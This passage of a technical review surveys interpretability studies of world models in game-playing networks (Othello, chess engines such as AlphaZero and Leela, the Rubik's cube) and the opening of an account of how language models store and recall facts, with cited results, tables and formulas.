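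## Does a readable board mean the network has a consistent model of the game?

A probe may read the right board in almost every position even if the network computes the board from many local rules that are sometimes wrong. Probe accuracy is an average, usually over games like those in the training data. For the network to have a consistent model, its predictions must also depend on the current board in the same way whatever moves led to it, even in positions that rarely occur in training.

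### Two tests of consistency

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed two tests that need only a network's output. The first checks whether the network makes the same predictions after different move orders that reach the same board, and the second checks whether it makes different predictions for different boards.

In Othello, the openings f5 f6 e6 and e6 f6 f5 lead to the same board. Black has d5, e4, e5, e6 and f5, White has d4 and f6, and White can play only d6 or f4. A consistent network should accept the same continuations after either opening, through to the end of the game. Since networks rarely give any move zero probability, Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if its probability is above 1%. The compression test samples 30 continuations that the network accepts after one move order. If the network rejects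 any of them after the other order, the pair of openings fails the test.

The boards after Black's f5 and after Black's e6 differ, but White has the same three replies to both: d6, f4 and f6. A network that confused the two boards would still predict a legal reply, and the confusion would only show one move later. If White plays f6, Black can then play e6 in the first game but not in the second, where e6 is already occupied. The second test, the distinction test, uses continuations like f6 then e6, which are legal on one board and illegal on the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also accepts on one board and rejects on the other. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct.

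Checking only the next move can make a useless model look good. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full, but its distinction recall is 0.

### Random games and real ones

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to the two Othello networks of Li and colleagues, one trained on random games and one on championship games. They also trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections. Each route gives a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal turn, and a linear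 probe could read the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy. The test scores were:

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
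| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The Othello network trained on random games does very well, which fits the finding that editing its internal board changes its moves as predicted. However, its compression score probably reflects openings more than later positions, because Vafa and colleagues looked for boards that occurred in at least two of 1,000 random games, and few boards recur after the first several moves.

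The championship network's score of zero is harder to interpret. Good players avoid bad moves, so a network trained on their games can give a legal but bad move a probability below 1%. The order of moves may also carry information about the players, as it does in chess, where Karvonen found an estimate of playing strength inside a network. Predicting human moves well could therefore require different predictions for the same board when it is reached by different move orders.

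Another experiment avoids this problem. Vafa and colleagues let each Othello network generate whole games but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. With no replacements, both networks always produced legal games. With 1% of moves replaced, the network trained on championship games completed 66% of games legally, and with 10% replaced, it completed 5%. The network trained on random games stayed at 97% or above. The championship network evidently fails to apply the rules reliably outside the kind of game it learned from, regardless of what its board probes show.

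The taxi network trained on random walks may have scored 0.50 on compression because of rare disagreements. If a continuation has 50 turns, each pair of routes involves about 1,500 predictions, and a single disagreement fails the pair. If errors are independent, disagreement on about one prediction in 2,200 would fail half the pairs. The score also depends on the threshold. In a smaller sample, lowering it from 1% to 0.01% raised compression from 0.46 to 0.79, with distinction recall still at 0.97. Lowering it to 0.0001% raised compression to 0.99 but cut recall to 0.11.

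The inconsistencies don't look random. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the network's routes, and the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

Some of the inconsistency seems to come from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer on the random walks for six passes instead of one, and it reached a compression score of 0.65. They also trained a network whose final activation had to contain enough information to predict its next activation, given the next token, which encourages the network to carry forward a compact summary of the current state. This network scored 0.71. When random turns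 replaced 75% of its choices, it completed 95% of routes, compared with 85% for the ordinary transformer.

### What a network assumes when it learns a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks use the board when they learn something new. They gave every Othello board in their test a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled move lists. They then looked at its predicted labels for other move lists, and repeated the process with 100 sets of labels. A network that learns in terms of boards should give f5 f6 e6 and e6 f6 f5 the same label every time, because both lead to the same board. Its labels for two different boards should agree no more often than chance.

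Training a transformer to predict Othello moves did not make it more likely to generalise by board. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, and an untrained one scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84.

The trained networks gave two different boards the same label more often when the boards had the same legal moves, like the boards after f5 and e6. The networks may still hold information about the full board. The last layer mainly serves to predict the next move, so a little further training may pick up legal moves most easily. A network that represents the board square by square would also tend to give similar answers for boards that differ in only a few squares, and this would count against it in the test.

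When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks on other properties of the board, such as whether black or white discs were in the majority, the networks with better scores tended to learn those properties better.

A transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly, but after further training to predict gravitational force, its force predictions didn't follow Newton's law. Formulas fitted to these predictions for five samples of solar systems gave five different, nonsensical laws.

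Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suggest that such a network can have a coherent model of a different kind. They used a simplified version of the task and gave the network continuous coordinates, whereas Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens. When the network could see 100 previous positions, linear probes read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$) and force less well (about 0.9). When it could see only two, they read force at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. Fitting an ellipse is a good way to continue an orbit and doesn't require computing force.

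These are probe results, so they don't show which quantities the networks used. But as with the failed probes for black and white in Othello, a network can fail a test for one proposed model because it uses a different one.

### Chess games designed to cause errors

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for positions in which chess networks break the rules. They trained 24 transformers with 12 layers each on random or real games. Each test game began with a 10-move opening from the network's training data, after which the network played Black against an opponent that made only legal moves. The strongest opponent tried every legal move and chose the one after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

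The opponent won if the network's top prediction was an illegal move, an incorrect end to the game or something that wasn't a move at all. For networks trained on the largest random and human datasets, the results were:

| Training | Legal moves in ordinary games (%) | Games broken by random opponent (%) | Games broken by strongest opponent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million random games | 99.86 | 67.3 | 97.2 |
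| The same, plus board prediction | 99.85 | 69.9 | 97.6 |
| 16 million human games | 99.85 | 10.7 | about 39 |
| The same, plus board prediction | 99.83 | 7.5 | about 35 |

A network that is right 99.86% of the time makes an error about once in 700 moves, and an opponent designed to cause errors can usually steer the game towards one. Training on more games helped. After training on only 500,000 random games, the network made an error in 99.6% of test games against the strongest opponent and 95.4% against a random one.

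These figures shouldn't be read as rates of illegal moves. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, the strongest opponent forced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false prediction that the game was over in 50.2%. Many networks also failed abruptly after 150 moves, the maximum length of their training games. This is a failure to generalise to longer games, but it is weak evidence about whether the networks have learned how a bishop moves.

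The human-trained network looks much more reliable, which seems to contradict the Othello results. This may be partly because its games are shorter. Against a random opponent, they lasted about 50 further moves on average, compared with 107 for the network trained on random games, probably because a network that imitates competent players soon checkmates a random opponent. The human-trained network also tends to stay in familiar positions. When Balogh and Jelasity began the games with 20, 40 or 60 random legal moves, the strongest opponent's success rate rose from about 39% to 67%, 79% and 86%.

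The Othello network might also make more errors against an opponent that searches for them. In one test, Vafa and colleagues replaced the network's move with the legal move to which it gave the lowest probability, and the network trained on random Othello games made almost no errors. But when Balogh and Jelasity used the same strategy against the chess network trained on 10 million random games, it caused errors in 51.6% of games, compared with 97.2% for the targeted search.

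### A board that the move predictor seems to ignore

Balogh and Jelasity also trained some networks to predict the board and the next move together. For the network trained on 10 million random games, this raised the accuracy of a linear board probe from 95.5% to 100%. But as the table shows, joint training made almost no difference to how often the opponents succeeded.

To find out why, the researchers compared two gradients at the last layer. One is the direction in which changing the activation would most increase the board probe's error, and the other is the equivalent direction for the move prediction's error. The average cosine distance between them (1 minus the cosine similarity) ranged from 0.966 to 1.000 across the 24 networks. The two directions are therefore almost perpendicular, so a small change that most affects the board reading would barely affect the move prediction.

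The networks' illegal moves also rarely matched errors in the probe's reading of the board. Balogh and Jelasity used another opponent that chose moves to mislead the probe. When the human-trained network replied with an illegal move, that move would have been legal on the probe's board only 19% of the time. With joint training, this fell to 2%. A probe may therefore show that a move is illegal even when the network predicts it.

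Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has at most a limited causal role in most of their networks. This conclusion is convincing for the board at the last layer, but not for the network as a whole. A board that is still readable at the last layer could be left over from earlier computation, as in the eight-layer Othello network of Hazineh and colleagues, where editing the board changed the predicted moves in the middle layers but not in the last two. Such edits have also changed the predicted moves of other chess networks.

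The same point may explain why joint training helped so little. Balogh and Jelasity attached the board predictor to the last layer, and the extra objective did not require the network to use the board when choosing moves. The network could therefore meet that objective by encoding an accurate board in directions of the last layer that the move predictor ignores.

### Training on the state helped with the Rubik's cube

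Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result with the Rubik's cube in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*. They trained transformers to predict a shortest solution to a scrambled cube. Some networks learned only to predict the solution. Others first learned to predict the colour of every square after a series of random turns, then learned to solve the cube. A third group learned both tasks at once.

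Linear probes decoded the cube's state more accurately from both groups of networks that had learned to predict it. To test whether the networks used this information, Gupta and colleagues replaced the internal representation of one cube with that of another cube, equally far from solved but needing different moves. The networks trained to predict the state switched to a good move for the new cube more often than those trained only on moves.

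They then applied reinforcement learning, in which a network attempts each cube several times and gets a reward for each attempt that solves it. For the standard three-by-three-by-three cube, the percentages solved were:

| Initial training | After the first half of the data | After ordinary training on all the data | After reinforcement learning on the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
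| State first, then moves | 23.5 | 24.2 | 27.9 |
| State and moves together | 25.7 | 26.8 | 29.6 |

The networks that had learned the state were better before reinforcement learning and gained about twice as much from it. Those that learned the state first had extra training data, which could explain some of their advantage. But the networks that learned both tasks together trained on the same cubes and solutions as those that learned only moves, with the state as an additional target. When Gupta and colleagues divided a fixed amount of data between the two tasks, most of the longer training runs did best with only about an eighth of the data used for learning the state.

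Another experiment varied the amount of state training across 41 networks for each size of cube. Networks with higher probe accuracy tended to gain more from reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.80 for the two-by-two-by-two cube and 0.35 for the larger one. Excluding the networks with the lowest probe accuracy raised the correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. These results don't show that the readable state itself caused the gains, since more state training could have improved both probe accuracy and the gains from reinforcement learning.

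### Why the studies disagree, and what would settle it

The chess and cube studies measure different kinds of success. Every turn of a Rubik's cube is legal, so a network can't make an illegal move. Gupta and colleagues measured how often networks solved the cube, while Balogh and Jelasity measured whether an opponent could force even one error. Better knowledge of the state could easily improve average performance and still leave rare positions in which the network fails.

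The networks also had different amounts to gain from training on the state. The larger chess networks already represented the board fairly accurately after learning only from moves. In the experiment with 41 networks, probes on the smaller cube identified only 39% of squares correctly without this training. Extra training on the state may help most when a network doesn't learn the state from predicting moves alone.

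Finally, the two studies looked for a causal role in different layers. Gupta and colleagues edited several layers but not the last, whereas Balogh and Jelasity measured gradients only at the last layer. Both studies attached the state predictor to the last layer, so its position can't fully explain their different results.

The most useful experiment would combine these methods on the same chess networks. Researchers could train some networks to predict the board from the last layer, some from a middle layer and some not at all, then edit the board at every layer and run the targeted search against each network. If training at a middle layer made edits more effective and errors harder to force, the problem with joint training was probably the layer at which Balogh and Jelasity applied it. If edits became more effective but errors were just as easy to force, the network would be using the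 board but applying the rules to it unreliably.

The experiment should include unfamiliar positions and exclude games longer than those in training. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) provides a suitable benchmark, built from 10 million games, in which networks have to reconstruct the exact board from a list of legal moves, including in games very unlike human play. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) trains networks on sequences of actions with the intermediate states either shown or hidden, then tests them on single steps they have never seen but could infer from the rules. A similar test in chess would help show whether seeing the board teaches a network the rules or only makes the board easier to read.

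## What does a strong chess network know, and how does it choose a move?

The chess networks discussed so far had to reconstruct the position from a list of moves. Engines such as AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Leela) give their networks the position itself, so we would expect the networks' activations to encode where the pieces are. The more interesting questions are what such a network has learned about good and bad positions, and whether it chooses a move by recognising familiar patterns or by working out what moves would follow.

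Both engines combine a network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for every legal move and an estimate of the game's outcome. The search uses these outputs to explore promising moves and replies, and the engine plays the move it has explored most. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the games' final results. Most of the studies below examine the network without the search, so any looking ahead has to happen within the network's layers. Leela's network alone is rated above 2600 on the website Lichess. In American tournaments, an intermediate player might have a rating of 1200 and a local champion 2100, though online ratings tend to be higher.

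### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so it can't have picked up human ideas from human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to test whether it had developed similar ideas. They defined a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number, such as whether the player to move has both bishops. Some concepts came from the evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish, and they programmed another 116 themselves. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, and repeated this for versions of the network saved during training.

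For many concepts, probes did poorly on the raw input, and on the network itself until about 32,000 of its million training steps. After that point in training, accuracy rose quickly from layer to layer over roughly the first ten layers and then levelled off.

To see how concepts relate to the network's estimate $v$ of the outcome, McGrath and colleagues fitted the formula

$$v \approx \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

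where $c$ lists how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one player has than the other, and $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1. After 128,000 steps, the weights in $w$ were close to the piece values that beginners learn. In a similar fit with broader concepts, material mattered early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000 steps.

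Probes and fitted formulas only show correlations, but a separate assessment by Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, supports this order. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between different versions of the network. He judged that the version at 16,000 training steps had only a crude grasp of material, while the version at 32,000, which beat it in all 100 games, had a solid one.

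McGrath and colleagues also found hints of look-ahead in the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 cases where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's score doesn't need to account for this, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's activations apparently already reflected the capture.

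### Concepts without human names

These probes could only find concepts that somebody had programmed. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used AlphaZero's search instead of human labels. For a given position, the search produces a best line of play and others that it rates clearly lower. They looked for a vector, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, whose dot product with the activations is higher at every step of the best line than at the same step of a worse one. The vector may represent something the best line brings about, such as more active pieces. Reversing the comparison gives vectors that may represent something the best line avoids.

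Many of the resulting vectors represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. For each concept, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the vectors. They then checked whether each remaining vector was easier to reconstruct from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in grandmasters' games. This second filter removed 27.1% of the rest.

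Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. In total, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster played the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough to justify a queen sacrifice a few moves later, which would lose if the pawn were not on h6.

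All four players improved, but this doesn't show that they learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues point out that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general. A group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped separate these explanations. The experiment with student networks did include such a comparison, and the networks learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. It is also still hard to say what the puzzles for one concept have in common.

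### Does Leela look ahead?

The Leela networks discussed here are transformers in which each of the 64 squares is a token, and attention can run between any two squares. They score a move using only the final activations at the piece's starting and destination squares. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a newer design of this kind that added more than 100 rating points to Leela. According to the paper, having one token per square makes activations easier to interpret.

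In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used this layout to test whether Leela represents later moves. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded puzzles that Leela got wrong, and also those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple patterns might be enough to solve them. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

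In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing one piece, that changed Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network's output. They chose such changes to try to exclude simple patterns that both networks use. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activation at one square and one layer with the activation from the altered board. They measured the fall in the log odds of the right move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability.

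In early layers, the square that the researchers had altered mattered most. In middle layers, the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) mattered most, and in late layers, the square of the player's first move (g6). At layer 10 (numbering from 0), patching the second-move square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares averaged 0.55.

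The attention head L12H12 often carries information from the square of the next move to the square of the immediate move. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting just the weight from h4 to g6, or the corresponding weight in other puzzles, to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

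Other heads seem to compute what the next move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the example, they would block information leaving h4 in the rook heads, so the network couldn't use those heads to find what a rook on h4 attacks. In the longer puzzles, this kind of blocking reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

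Finally, they trained a probe to predict the next-move square. Given the square of the immediate move, $s$, the probe scores every square $y$ as

$$h_y^\top A\, h_s + c$$

where $h_y$ and $h_s$ are the activations at the two squares and training sets the matrix $A$ and the offset $c$. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

The results from the patching, the attention heads and the probe are all evidence that Leela looks ahead in these puzzles. But the researchers chose puzzles that Leela solved and that were likely to require looking ahead, so the results don't show how often Leela does this in ordinary play.

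*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines. The network represents the fifth move of a line and, weakly, the seventh, counting both players' moves. In puzzles with two roughly equally good lines, altering the squares of one line often raised the probability of the other, so the network seems to compare alternatives.

However, the mechanism depends strongly on the type of puzzle. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves elsewhere, especially if this leads to checkmate. When three successive moves go to different squares, no single head matters much. Cruz concludes that the results can't show whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

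### Solutions that disappear in the last layer

The network may not play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the logit lens to read out the move that Leela would play if it stopped after each layer. This method skips the later layers and passes the activations straight to the output stage. Playing the moves from layer 5 gave a rating of 993, and playing those from layer 10 gave only 1082, compared with 2268 for the full network.

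In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. The solution to a forgotten puzzle usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. In 97.0% of cases, the network's estimate of the outcome was higher after the right move than after the move it played.

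A middle layer might have found the right move by luck, so they repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching showed the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects, and probes predicted the next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. They also tested attention head L12H12 in puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. After they cut the one attention weight, the right move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles. Look-ahead through this head was therefore essential for some of the lost solutions, but not for most.

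Sandmann and colleagues attribute the losses to a learned preference for safe play. Moves read from late layers do more to protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats than those from earlier layers. When the researchers added a vector at layer 13 that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The same change raised the share solved in a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. Adding random vectors had much less effect.

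The steering results may also be explained by a push towards aggressive moves. Puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive, so such a push will sometimes produce the right move even if the network never found it. Steering with the same vector also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The evidence that the network had computed a solution therefore comes mainly from the repeated look-ahead tests.

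The training objective doesn't seem to be the problem. On the forgotten puzzles, the search used in training devoted 93.1% of its exploration to the right move, so the network would have learned to play that move if such positions had occurred in training. It probably learned a preference that works in ordinary games but fails in these unusual positions.

### Following a missed checkmate

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to follow the whole computation in a newer Leela network. (This is a different team from the Lin and colleagues who studied Othello-GPT.) They trained a substitute for every MLP and attention layer. The MLP substitute, a transcoder, takes the same input $x$ as the MLP and learns to reproduce its output:

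$$z = \text{Top-}K(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D z + b_D$$

Top-$K$ keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, so only a few entries of $z$, called features, are active on a square. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder approximates the step from input to output. The attention substitute replaces the heads with many simpler ones. Each carries a single number between squares, and only a few are active per square.

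The researchers looked at where each feature was most active, described it with a rule and measured precision (how often the rule holds where the feature is active) and recall (how often the feature is active where the rule holds):

| What the feature seems to detect | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100 | 100 |
| Squares that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7 | 85.8 |
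| A piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0 | 86.6 |
| Squares that an opposing rook defends along its row | 99.3 | 23.8 |
| Where the player's queen or rook could give mate | 64.5 | 75.2 |
| Where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0 | 10.0 |
| Where the network's top move will land | 99.2 | 78.7 |

The descriptions fit features for simple facts about the board very well, but they fit features for tactical ideas less well. Low recall may mean that a feature covers only some of the cases its description includes, so the names for tactical features are approximate.

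In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture on g7. It gave a queen capture on d7 26.1%.

The mate works because White's bishop on d3 supports the queen on h7 and Black's rook on f7 doesn't defend h7. Lin and colleagues found features for both facts. Cutting the attention from d3 to h7 in three bishop features reduced the probability of the mating move to 23.4%. When they copied the rook-defence feature from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended h7 too, the probability fell to 9.3%. This drop is good evidence that the network uses information about the rook's defence in this position, because the edit changed one specific fact and had the expected effect.

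Lin and colleagues also found that a white pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, made the network less likely to choose the mating move. Removing the pawn raised the move's probability to 91.7%, and switching off only the feature for a pawn on g2 raised it to 90.6%. They suggest that the network overvalues defence. For instance, the pawn protects White's queen on h3, and switching off the pawn feature weakened a feature related to exchanging queens by 37%.

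This can only be part of the explanation, because directly suppressing the queen-exchange feature raised the probability of mate by less than 4 percentage points, while switching off the pawn feature raised it by about 62. Simulating a rook threat on g7 that appears when the pawn feature is off also had little effect, reducing the probability of the pawn capture by only about 3 points.

The network seems to build up support for several moves at once, using largely separate features, whereas a program that checked every move for checkmate would have played the queen capture with certainty. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves in many positions. On average, 7% of all the features on the two lists appeared on both. In positions where the network clearly favoured one move, the average was 1.6%.

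### How much is stored pattern?

Positions unlike those in training can help separate stored patterns from computation. Chess960 is ordinary chess except that the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, so memorised openings are useless. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search but plays Chess960 much worse. They probed it for six strategic concepts in ordinary positions and in 240 Chess960 positions labelled by experts.

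Probes trained on ordinary positions were less accurate in Chess960. The best method's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts (strong, secure squares for a knight) and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. Accuracy also declined with depth, from 70–85% in early layers to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers depart from human concepts.

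The loss of accuracy could also come from the probes, since those trained on ordinary games may have learned features that merely accompany an outpost in those games. Training new probes on Chess960 alone didn't restore accuracy, but 240 positions are few for fitting a probe to activations with 1,024 numbers. Late layers may also stop representing a concept once the network has used it to choose a move.

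Results are more mixed in unfamiliar positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a transformer trained to imitate moves followed the rules reliably in positions very unlike its training data. It adapted its strategy only partly to Chess960 and to Horde, a variant in which one side has only pawns. Against players on Lichess, however, it was nearly as good at Chess960 as at standard chess, which memorised positions alone can't explain.

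In Leela, too, stored patterns and computation are hard to separate. Training fixed what the attention head L12H12 does, but the squares it connects depend on the position. The network therefore uses learned routines to compute something new for each position. These routines are narrower than a general search, which would treat a sacrifice like any other move, and general preferences such as keeping the king safe can override their results. Repeating the patching tests on Chess960 puzzles would show how far the routines extend beyond familiar kinds of position.

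### Does weaker play mean less knowledge?

The Maia networks predict the moves, including mistakes, that a human player of a given rating would make. Changing the rating changes the predicted moves, even for the same position and weights. Researchers can therefore ask whether the network has less knowledge at a low rating or uses the same knowledge differently. Evaluators of AI systems face a similar question when a prompt makes a model perform poorly.

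*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2 in over a million positions where it blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. Linear probes for 172 concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate at every rating, and probes trained at one rating also worked at others.

They then retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into moves, with a separate version for each of 71 concepts. In another test, they left the weights unchanged and strengthened features related to the concept, which they found with a sparse autoencoder. The network chose the best move in the following percentages of cases:

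| Rating given to the network | Original | Stronger features | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

Strengthening random features gave only 16.3% in the lowest group. A last layer retrained only on activations from the highest rating reached 80.0% in the same group, so the information needed to choose the better move must be present at low ratings in nearly the same form.

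Probe accuracy may stay constant across ratings because Maia-2 processes the board before the rating has any influence, and could already have computed many of these concepts by then. The retrained layers are stronger evidence, but each was trained only on positions where its own concept mattered, and they mostly did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts. The researchers had in effect chosen which concept the network should focus on, and making that choice is a large part of chess skill. The experiment shows that low-rated play leaves useful knowledge unused, but not that the network could have selected the right knowledge by itself.

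Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, measured where the computation takes place in Maia-3, a newer network with eight layers. Litman removed each attention head in turn and recorded how much the score of a move changed. If $m_l$ is the total change from removing the heads in layer $l$ one at a time, the average depth is

$$\frac{\sum_l l\, m_l}{\sum_l m_l}$$

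If layer 2 contributes 3 and layer 6 contributes 1, the average depth, weighted by contribution, is 3. If layer 6's contribution then rises to 3, the average becomes 4, even though layer 2 contributes as much as before.

Something similar happened when Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500. The average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for similar attacks by other pieces. A head in layer 2 contributed about the same at every rating, but for the knight moves, two heads in layers 5 and 7 came to contribute four to eight times as much as they had at first. The head in layer 5 attends along knight moves.

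The shift probably doesn't come from looking further ahead, because it was no larger for mate-in-three puzzles than for mate-in-one puzzles. It also doesn't come only from growing confidence in good moves, because blunders shifted deeper even as they became less likely.

Litman's result is compatible with that of Jiao and colleagues. Facts about the current board could be equally available at every rating, while heads that compute what a move would achieve have more influence at high ratings. But removing a head measures only its effect on the output. A head with little effect at 700 may not detect the double attack, or it may detect it without influencing the move. Probing the head's output for double attacks at both ratings would help distinguish these possibilities.

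## How do language models store and fetch facts?

A chess network's input contains all the information it needs about the current board. A language model completing "The capital of France is" instead has to retrieve the answer from its weights and move it to the word "is", where the model predicts the next word.

### From "France" to "Paris"

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies how GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) recall facts. The researchers gave each model about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They then blocked parts of the computation to see which ones the answer depended on.

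In this account, MLPs in the early layers first add information about France to the residual stream at "France". Attention then carries the relation, "capital of", to the last position, "is". Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the capital from the residual stream at "France" and add it to the stream at "is". The output stage turns the result into "Paris".

To check the first step, they applied the logit lens to the vector at the subject's last token and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. When they used the average of the subject's initial token vectors instead, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers add most of this information.

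To test the other steps, the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the subject in several neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, but at earlier layers, so the relation seems to reach the last position before the attribute does. Attention heads extracted the attribute in about 70% of predictions, and the account doesn't fully explain the rest.

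The network may not need to select the right attribute in one step. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes some heads that read the subject and add many of its attributes, even irrelevant ones, and others that read the relation and add many possible answers, whoever or whatever the subject is. Mixed heads read both. Suppose the first two kinds contribute these scores:

| Heads | Paris | French | London |
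|---|---|---|---|
| Reading "France" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reading "capital" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither kind of head singles out Paris, but their sum does.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

The information about France has to come from the weights of the MLPs. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had proposed a way to read those weights. Leaving out offsets, an MLP computes

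$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

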